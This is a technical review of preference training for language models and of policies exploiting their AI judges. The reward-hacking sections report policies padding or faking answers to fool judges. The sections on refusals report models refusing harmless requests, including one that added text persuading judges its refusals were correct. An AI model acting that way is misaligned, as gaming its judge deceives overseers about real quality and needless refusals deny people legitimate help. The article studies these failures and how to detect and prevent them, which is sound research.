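Truthfulness had the best average over the three tests, but the team chose helpfulness, the runner-up, because truthfulness was the least correlated with the other aspects. Although the averages are so close that either choice seems defensible, truthfulness scored 12.5 points higher on the hard pairs. Style could influence the verdicts much more when this judge scored helpfulness. The online stage used a newer judge, Qwen3.6-27B, which reached 80.9% on the same pairs when scoring helpfulness, so changing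 the judge removed most of that weakness.

Xu and colleagues conclude that scoring only helpfulness is a safe simplification. However, their ablation compares the judge's accuracy and does not train one policy on helpfulness and another on all four aspects. It also omits the accuracy of the four-score average that the helpfulness score replaced.

The smaller version of Apertus 1.5 had only the online stage, so its scores before and after DPO provide only one row of a transfer table, with nothing to compare it to.

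| Test | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general answer quality) | 20.6 | 32.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 85.8 | 89.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| ToxiGen (recognising toxic statements) | 73.3 | 81.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| HellaSwag | 71.4 | 66.9 |

Truthfulness and instruction following both improved under a judge that scored only helpfulness. These gains may not have carried over from helpfulness, because the policy was also trained directly in both. The judge's definition of helpfulness included correctness, and about 15% of the prompts came from datasets of precise instructions. Scoring an aspect did not guarantee a gain on it either. In the larger version, the offline stage scored instruction following as one of four aspects, but the average on instruction-following tests fell from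 88.5% to 84.1%.

### Why correlation does not prove transfer

Even a high correlation leaves many pairs on which two aspects disagree. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the probability that two aspects put a random pair of answers in the same order is:

$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For the Apertus correlations of 0.916 and 0.838, this gives agreement on 87% and 82% of pairs, so the aspects disagree on about 13% to 18%. With the corrected correlations, they disagree on about 23% to 28%. These figures are approximate because real scores on a five-point scale bunch near the top.

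Most of the disagreements are on close pairs. If two aspects have a correlation of 0.7, the second agrees with the helpfulness order 69% of the time when the helpfulness gap is 0.5 standard deviations of such gaps, and about 98% of the time when it is 2. The smaller Apertus policy wrote 12 answers per prompt, and the best and worst of 12 typically differ by about 2.3 such standard deviations. On pairs this far apart, helpfulness and truthfulness should almost always agree.

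Agreement on the pairs still doesn't settle what the policy learns from them. Suppose that answers vary independently in accuracy and in detail, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two scores are:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \text{accuracy} + 0.5 \times \text{detail}$$

$$\text{truthfulness} = \text{accuracy} - 0.2 \times \text{detail}$$

Before training, helpfulness and truthfulness scores have a correlation of 0.79. Adding detail slightly lowers truthfulness because each extra claim could be wrong. If a policy's accuracy is hard to improve, the policy can still learn to add detail. Two more units of detail raise helpfulness by 1.0 and lower truthfulness by 0.4. The correlation describes the answers the policy gave before training, and training can change whichever trait of those answers is easiest to change.

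The high correlations among the four Apertus scores could also come from how the answers were scored. One judge produced all four scores, and its instructions overlap, since the helpfulness prompt also tells it to mark down fabricated content. If the judge based all four scores on a general impression of each answer, they would correlate highly even if the aspects themselves were only loosely related.

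### A transfer table for summaries

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, ran the full test on summarisation. They collected summaries of news, medical papers, meetings and other kinds of document from 13 models of very different quality. Llama-3-70B then judged each summary by sentence and key fact to measure faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that agree with the document, completeness is the share of the document's key facts that the summary covers, and conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

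The researchers used DPO to train three copies of Llama-3-8B, each on pairs selected by their scores on a single aspect. The chosen summary had to score at least 80% on that aspect, and the rejected one at least 20 points lower. They trained another copy on pairs selected by the average of the three scores. They also merged the three single-aspect models by averaging the weights that training had added. The table gives the starting scores and then the changes in percentage points.

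| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score, %) | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Faithfulness only | +7.8 | −0.6 | +23.6 |
| Completeness only | −1.8 | +5.7 | −1.2 |
| Conciseness only | +1.3 | −9.0 | +44.2 |
| Average of the three scores | +6.7 | +3.1 | +20.9 |
| Three single-aspect models merged | +3.8 | +2.5 | +14.1 |

Each single-aspect model did best on its own target, and gains carried over more from faithfulness to conciseness than the reverse. Training on faithfulness produced about half the conciseness gain of direct training on conciseness (23.6 points versus 44.2), while training on conciseness produced only a sixth of the possible faithfulness gain. This is probably because a policy can avoid unfaithful sentences by keeping to the main facts, which also makes the summary concise, whereas cutting sentences does less to make the remaining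 ones accurate.

Training on other aspects never improved completeness. Training on conciseness lowered it by 9.0 points, more than training on completeness raised it. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the best available summary for each aspect, without using rejected summaries. Completeness fell to 54.5% when they chose summaries by faithfulness and to 48.3% when they chose them by conciseness.

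A single correlation could not have predicted these results, because a correlation is the same in both directions and the transfer between faithfulness and conciseness differed by direction.

The main weakness is that Llama-3-70B supplied both the training labels and the scores in the table, so the gains on the diagonal are probably inflated. Song and colleagues report that the overall trends in their experiments were the same with GPT-4o as the evaluator. Human annotators also checked 70 summaries for the model trained on the average and found gains over the starting model on all three aspects. They did not check the single-aspect models, so the evidence for the trade-offs comes only from automatic evaluation. However, bias towards the training labels is a less likely explanation for losses than for gains, and the nine-point fall in completeness is large.

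### Quality, factuality and safety in pretraining

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) reports another set of single-target runs, from a much earlier stage of training, when a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters was still learning to continue ordinary documents. The model wrote 16 continuations of a passage, each 128 tokens long. A judge scored them, and online DPO trained the model on the best and the worst. In the safety run, the document's original continuation was also a candidate.

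The table gives the results for three separate runs. The quality score is a win rate against the starting model, so the starting model scores 50% by definition. The general benchmark score is the average of eight standard tests, and the last column shows the score on each run's own target.

| Run | Quality win rate (%) | General benchmarks (%) | Target score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 47.6 | – |
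| Quality | 86.3 | 50.8 | – |
| Factuality | 84.0 | 50.5 | 57.6, up from 42.3 |
| Safety | 73.6 | 49.1 | 91.1, up from 76.9 |

Tan and colleagues added a quality reward to both the factuality and safety runs, so the high quality scores in those runs don't show that gains transferred. They also found that optimising for safety did not optimise for factuality, or the reverse, and conclude that a team wanting both has to reward both.

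Scores on the general benchmarks rose in all three runs, although they were not part of any reward. Yuan and colleagues' scores on similar tests mostly fell. The small model was trained on ordinary documents, which are closer to the benchmark material than chat requests are, and it started from much lower scores. Either could plausibly explain the difference.

The clearest examples of safety without quality came from training in which no judge rewarded quality. In experiments that trained the model from scratch, learning from safe rewrites of the documents raised the safety score from 85.2% to 96.7%, but the quality win rate against the existing Llama model rose only from 1.3% to 1.6%. In another variant, a model that learned from its own single continuations, without a judge, collapsed into producing meaningless but safe strings of words and symbols.

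### Safety and unnecessary refusals

An assistant can also become safer by refusing too much. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda and colleagues, 2025) studied this over five rounds. It used CARES, a set of more than 18,000 synthetic medical prompts split almost evenly between harmless requests and three levels of harm.

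In each round, the policy answered every training prompt once, and a judge classified the answer as accepting, cautious or refusing. The researchers first trained on these single answers, marked good or bad, using KTO. DPO needs pairs, so they had the original model write a second answer with the opposite behaviour and kept it only if the judge confirmed that behaviour. They continued with whichever version scored better on held-out prompts.

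The safety score gives full credit for accepting a harmless request and for refusing a harmful one. It gives full or partial credit for caution on the milder harmful requests. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refused or answered with caution. GPT-4o-mini did the final evaluation.

The clearest failure was in Meditron-8B, a Llama model with extra training on medical texts. After one round in which it judged its own answers, its safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but its rate of wrongful refusals rose from 17% to 79%.

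The safety score makes this look better than it is. With the four kinds of prompt equally common, a model that refused everything would score 0.75. Meditron's 0.81 implies that it handled nearly all the harmful prompts correctly and accepted about a fifth of the harmless ones. Its F1 score for detecting harmful prompts, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.82 to 0.90, but refusing everything would have given 0.86. To choose between versions, the researchers used a measure that gives 60% of the weight to the safety score and 40% to avoiding wrongful refusals. On that measure, Meditron fell from about 0.67 to 0.57.

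The result is more surprising because the training signal penalised refusals of harmless requests. However, three quarters of the prompts were harmful, and the mildest of these can look innocent. One is a request for advice on how to encourage patients to consider additional treatments in a way that fits their best interests. A policy that cannot distinguish such requests from harmless ones will usually score higher by refusing ambiguous requests.

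Other models did better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's safety score rose from 0.63 to 0.71 in the first round. Over five rounds, the two Llama models kept the best balance between safety and avoiding wrongful refusals. Gains levelled off after the early rounds.

The choice of judge also affected the balance between safety and wrongful refusals. Nghiem and colleagues used a small Llama model as an outside judge for Meditron and Mistral, both in its original form and after fine-tuning it on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. The fine-tuned judge led to higher safety scores and more wrongful refusals than the original. Meditron's own verdicts understated how strict it had become, so self-judging would not have reliably revealed the change.

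The same side effect appeared in Apertus 1.5, a general assistant. On a set of requests that resemble harmful ones, the smaller version refused 7.6% before the DPO stage and 79.0% after it, while the larger version went from 24.7% to 67.6%. Some of these requests are reasonable to refuse, so the increases are more informative than the rates themselves.

The smaller version's judge had scored only helpfulness, so this problem can occur without a safety judge. About 11% of the training prompts came from safety datasets, and the judge may have scored refusals as the most helpful responses to those prompts. Xu and colleagues did not run a version without those prompts, so this explanation is untested. It also cannot fully explain the problem, because reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had already raised the larger version's refusals from 2.9% to 24.7%.

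### Ways to protect several aspects at once

Averaging the aspect scores is the simplest remedy. Of the DPO approaches in the summarisation study, only averaging and merging improved all three aspects, and averaging scored higher than merging on each. It kept 86% of the single-aspect models' gain in faithfulness, 54% in completeness and 47% in conciseness.

Preference pairs chosen by average score can still train the policy in the wrong direction on one aspect. The two invented summaries below would form a valid pair under the study's thresholds.

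| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 70 | 75 | 98 | 81 |
| Rejected | 95 | 65 | 20 | 60 |

Training on the pair teaches the policy to prefer the less faithful summary, because its large gain in conciseness outweighs its loss of faithfulness in the average. Aspects whose scores vary most have the most influence on an average. Dividing each aspect's scores by their standard deviation before averaging would make their influence more equal, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give faithfulness.

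Splitting one score into several also helps only if the new scores carry more information. Song and colleagues compared a single overall rating from 1 to 5 with three separate ratings on the same scale. The separate ratings agreed better with human judgments (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.47), but the trained policies had the same average score, 66.2%. Checking individual sentences and key facts raised it to 73.5%. With the coarse ratings, the judge preferred almost any language model's summary to those of older summarisers, so many of the pairs gave much the same training signal.

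The training method can also shift the balance between aspects. When the researchers replaced DPO with KTO and kept the same feedback, the average was almost unchanged at 73.0%. Faithfulness was 80.9%, below the starting model, and conciseness was 78.8%.

Using separate judges for separate prompts avoids averaging. LLM-jp-4 was trained this way for helpfulness and safety. The method suits aspects that matter on different requests, and a team can check each set of labels separately. But the policy has to tell these kinds of request apart, and the healthcare results show that it can get this badly wrong. A team using this method should include many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and have the judge mark down refusals of them.

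A minimum score on a protected aspect is stricter. In the simplest version, a team ranks answers by helpfulness or by an average, then discards any pair whose chosen answer is less truthful than the rejected one. This would remove the invented pair above. Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.7, the rule would discard about a quarter of random pairs, but only about 2% when the team pairs the best and worst of 12 answers. It requires scores on the protected aspect only for the two answers in each pair. None of these studies compared this rule with plain averaging, so its benefit is still a guess. It also cannot stop a policy from learning to add detail in the way described earlier, because most of those pairs would pass.

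A limit on the finished model catches that kind of drift because it applies to the policy's behaviour after training. In the summarisation table, the model trained only on conciseness has the highest average, 75.4% compared with 73.5% for the one trained on the average score. A team choosing by average would have picked it and lost nine points of completeness. A rule that no aspect may fall more than one point below the starting model would have excluded it. For an assistant, the protected measures should include wrongful refusals as well as safety, since a model can improve on either one while getting worse on the other.

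In the last stage of training the smaller Apertus model, Xu and colleagues had a judge write feedback on how each answer could better follow the project's charter, a published statement of the model's principles. The model learned to answer as it would have with that feedback. Its win rate on charter alignment was 73.2% when it wrote its own feedback and 67.4% when an outside judge wrote it. The team chose the outside judge anyway, because self-written feedback lowered mathematics performance by about 3%.

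A team with a limited budget probably only needs to train on one or two aspects and measure all the others after every round. Scoring 500 held-out answers on four aspects takes 2,000 judge calls. If the score on an untrained aspect falls by more than the evaluation's margin of error, the team can add that aspect to the training score in the next round.

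## Recognising a model that exploits its judge

Measurements on held-out answers can also show that the trained aspect itself has not improved. In judge exploitation, the training judge's scores rise but real quality does not. For example, a policy may pad its answers because the judge scores longer answers higher. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), when a policy trains against a fixed reward model, the model's scores almost always rise, while quality as judged by people improves for a while and then often declines.

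### Why repeated training finds the judge's errors

A judge's score is the answer's quality plus an error. Suppose that across the policy's answers, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the highest-scoring of four answers is then 0.92 points better than a typical answer, and the judge overrates it by 0.23 points. Training on such choices helps because most of the difference in scores comes from quality.

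The judge's errors matter more once the policy's answers to a prompt become similar. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.2, errors account for 86% of the variance in scores. Quality can then fall, because a habit that lowers an answer's quality by 0.3 points but makes the judge overrate it by 0.5 points gives it a higher score than an otherwise equal answer.

Each round also produces new answers, and some may trigger a consistent error in the judge. If a misleading habit appears in one answer in 1,000, a round with four answers to each of 10,000 prompts contains about 40 examples. If the judge ranks those examples first, DPO makes the habit more common in the next round.

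### A gold judge that was itself deceived

Real quality is hard to measure, so researchers often use a stronger judge's scores instead. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as this gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores.

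The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, gave only a score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote out their reasoning before scoring. They were trained first to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then by reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

The policies were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each was trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with the score from a small training judge as the reward. The training judge and the gold judge then both scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

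Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Their gold scores had fallen by the end of training whatever the judge's size, though larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. Penalising drift from the starting model did not prevent the decline at any of the four strengths tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy.

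With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read about 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that persuaded judges the refusal was correct. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against this behaviour, but the judge still gave high scores.

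The behaviour also worked on a judge that was not used in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies scored much lower.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective at producing policies that satisfy the gold judge. That is accurate, but a team that wants a useful assistant could be worse off with reasoning judges, because neither the training judge's scores nor the gold judge's revealed that refusing to write a harmless essay is unhelpful. With non-reasoning judges, the falling gold scores at least showed that something was wrong.

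### Why agreement on a static test misled

Before training any policy, the researchers measured how well each small judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 examples. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's scoring criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
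| 8B, reasoning, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with scoring criteria had the highest agreement, but training with it led to falling gold scores. Gold scores rose with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, even though its agreement was nearly the lowest. The test answers came from the same dataset as the judges' training examples, so they did not include the unusual answers that the policies later learned to write.

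Training the small judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning caused the difference between the two outcomes. The small judge may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, in which case a policy that learned to deceive the small judge would also deceive the gold one. The experiment cannot separate these effects, so a team that trains its judge on a stronger model's reasoning should not rely on that model to check the result.

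### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

Exploitation might depend mainly on the judge's ability, or on how that ability compares with the policy's. The second possibility matters for teams that use last year's model to train this year's.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as its fixed judge. The rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell. When they weakened the judge further, by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the policy began exploiting it sooner. But weakening the judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap in ability between judge and policy, so we can't tell from this test which of the two led to the earlier exploitation.

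Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by training two policies against eight judges, in 12 pairings and 42 runs. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and they solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The judges were not shown the correct answers and replied only yes or no. GRPO used how strongly the judge favoured yes as the reward.

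Wang measured each judge's ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Wang measured exploitation by the fooled fraction, which is roughly the share that a judge later accepts of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which initially answered 33% of held-out problems correctly.

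| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, start to step 150 (%) | Correct at step 150 (%) | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68 to 100 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57 to 91 | 25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47 to 58 | 33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 60 to 91 | 11 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 60 to 88 | 30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62 to 100 | 2 | 0.99 |
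| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59 to 94 | 21 | 0.85 |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but none of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy by more than four points at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one gained 2.2, which could be due to chance, so the judges may not have caused its lack of progress.

Better judges were fooled less. Across the 12 pairings, the fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap between judge and policy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger advantage over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. If the gap predicted how long a judge resists being fooled, the small policy should have taken at least as long to fool its judge. In a planned comparison, it instead reached a fooled fraction of one half 3.5 times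 sooner.

The evidence favours the judge's own ability, but not conclusively. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not statistically separate the two correlations. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the policy, so the study hardly covers the situation that worried Kenton and colleagues. AUC is also an incomplete guide, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC but quite different fooled fractions.

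### Predicting which error a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a team can identify the first exploited error before training begins. They studied 14 known types of empty answer that some judges accept as correct, such as a bare claim to be right. For each type they calculated its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Exposure is the expected number of empty answers rewarded per training step. It is the product of *N*, *p* and *f*, where *N* is the number of answers in a step (256 here), *p* is the probability that the starting policy writes an empty answer, and *f* is the probability that the judge accepts it.

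In one run, the policy wrote one type 2.13% of the time and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted another type 90% of the time, but the policy wrote it only 0.59% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. Auditing only the judge would have identified the second type as the bigger risk, but the policy exploited the first, at step 60, within the predicted range of 44 to 153 steps.

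The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and seven judges. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The type with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the type the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The researchers recorded predictions before ten further runs and got nine right.

All the exploitation in the main experiment happened on hard prompts. GRPO reinforces an accepted empty answer most strongly when the other answers to the same prompt fail. Such an answer pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on the hard prompts as on the easy ones.

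Exposure predicts only which type of error the policy exploits first. In six runs the policy later exploited a second type, which the judge accepted more often than the first. Only 19 of the unmodified policy's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 error types, so Lyu and colleagues had to add such answers to its fine-tuning data. Runs without these added answers showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

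The method also depends on a list of known errors. Wang's policies fooled their judges with fluent solutions that contained a wrong step, which Lyu's detectors would miss because they ignore any answer with real mathematical work. This difference in how the judges were fooled may explain why the two studies disagree about accurate judges. Of two related judges in Lyu's experiment, the more accurate one was exploited in all three hard-prompt runs and the other in one. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is informative when the exploited answers are ordinary, as Wang's were, but it doesn't measure how the judge scores rare empty answers.

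### What carries over to rounds of DPO

The experiments by Liu, Wang and Lyu all used direct rewards, so the policy could respond to a newly found error in the judge at the next step. In DPO the labels stay fixed within a round, so the policy cannot benefit from a new error until the judge labels the next batch. This should slow exploitation, but Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found exploitation after only two rounds.

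Zhou's policy, Qwen3-4B, answered GSM8K problems in a format that discouraged reasoning and kept its accuracy low. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them itself without seeing the correct answers. DPO then trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. On the full test set, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In an extended run of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy did not clearly change.

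When Zhou labelled the pairs by the correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly moved. The self-judged labels were therefore the cause, not DPO itself. Zhou writes the gap as:

$$\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - am$$

Here *a* is the policy's accuracy, *f* is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and *m* is the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*, so a policy that is usually right leaves little room for this kind of exploitation. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. Chance also affects the outcome, since a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy exploited its own judging in three of five runs.

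Other work on DPO has produced mixed results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent overoptimisation with DPO and two related methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained iteratively against one reward model and found no consistent sign of exploitation, because scores on mathematics, exam questions and truthfulness stayed largely stable. Stable scores rule out serious damage to those skills, but they don't show that the gains measured by the reward model were real.

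Exposure probably matters in preference training too, though it would be counted differently. The lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in their main runs was 1.92 accepted answers per 256. At that rate, a round of 40,000 sampled answers would contain about 300, all available before the policy has changed. If most of them ranked first for their prompts, they could supply 3% of the pairs in a round of 10,000. Nobody has tested how many such pairs DPO needs before the model learns to exploit the judge.

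Hard prompts are probably risky in DPO too. If three honest attempts fail and the judge accepts an empty answer, the empty answer becomes the chosen response. On an easy prompt, it would have to compete with correct answers.

### Checks for each round

After each round, the team can run several checks on the new policy's responses to held-out prompts and compare the results with those from the previous round and the starting model.

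An outside judge from another model family catches errors that only the training judge makes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a clinical counselling policy trained on one reward model, and its scores from three outside judges all fell. GLM 5.2's score, for example, dropped from a peak of 3.69 to a final 3.37. But an outside judge misses errors that it shares with the training judge. After Zhou's two rounds, a Gemma judge not used in training accepted 92% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 76%. A fall in the outside score is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than a rise is of improvement.

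People are good at noticing strange behaviour that nobody thought to measure, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the refusals. If 3% of answers show the same exploit, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At 1%, the chance is 63%, so reading the answers whose scores rose most is also worthwhile. Readers need enough time to check facts because they can easily miss a mistake in a fluent answer, such as a solution in Wang's study that was correct until the final addition.

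A team can use tasks with known answers to catch wrong answers that read well, but not faults in tone, style or open-ended advice. The correct answers must stay out of both the training data and the judge's prompt. The team should record the policy's accuracy and the share of wrong answers that the training judge accepts. In self-rewarding training, it should also have the original judge score the new answers, because otherwise a change in the judge could look like a change in the policy.

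Measured gains also depend on how the policy generates its test answers. In Wang's study, 50 steps of training raised the larger policy's accuracy by 23 points when it sampled answers at random, but by only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance, when it gave its most likely answer. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent. A team should test with the settings users will get.

Length and repetition are very easy to measure. In the three Gemma runs with exploitation, the share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Checking length alone misses a lot of exploitation, though. The wrong answers that fooled Zhou's Qwen judge became shorter, and in most of Wang's pairings, wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than wrong answers that did not.

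Repeated phrases across unrelated prompts can be more revealing. Wahi describes an automatic prompt optimiser that opened every explanation with the same preamble, full of the judge's preferred terms. The judge's own text is also worth tracking. As Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to exploit its judge, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Disagreement between judges helps a team decide which answers people should read, but agreement is weak evidence of quality. Zhou accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all accepted it, and after two rounds 55% of the wrong answers still passed. Training on the panel's verdict raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share that a larger judge outside the panel accepted from 56% to 85%. A team should therefore keep at least one judge out of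 training.

The table shows invented results for three rounds, with 500 known-answer tasks.

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge's average score (out of 10) | 6.1 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Outside judge's win rate against the start (%) | 50 | 61 | 66 | 65 |
| Accuracy on known answers (%) | 58 | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| Wrong answers the training judge accepts (%) | 30 | 32 | 38 | 61 |
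| Median length (words) | 240 | 255 | 265 | 260 |

The team should reject round 3 and keep the round 2 model. The training judge's score rose as much as before, but nothing else improved, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose by 23 points. With about 200 wrong answers per round, that rise is far too large to be chance. Tracking answer length would not have revealed the problem. If random label noise had caused the late decline, the training judge's score would probably have stalled or fallen too.

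### Making the judge harder to exploit

The most effective defence in these studies was to have the judge solve the problem itself before assessing the policy's answer. In Zhou's experiments, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. Exploitation during DPO was also prevented by using verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, although accuracy still did not improve.

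Having the judge write its own answer first requires a judge that can solve the task. In a programming test, this made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly easier to fool but helped larger ones. It may also do little for open-ended requests, where the judge cannot just check whether two answers match. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, the judge, GPT-4.1, is instructed to write its own answer first, yet a Llama policy that Liu and colleagues had trained with a pairwise reasoning judge still scored 86.2%, partly by adding invented requirements that the policy's own answer met.

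Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to argue against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, and held up for much longer with the critic. Training with rewards for correct answers peaked at 77.3%. The critic needed a strict word limit, because without one it learned to win by writing at length. The model exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one at a time, so pairwise judging is not a safeguard in itself.

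A team can also update the judge between rounds. In the counselling study, penalties that changed during training raised the final GLM 5.2 score from 3.37 to 3.80. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model in each round and found that overoptimisation shrank, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option but left less room for improvement. The experiment used a gold reward model as its source of truth, so a team should not expect the same benefit if its new labels come from the judge that the model is already exploiting.
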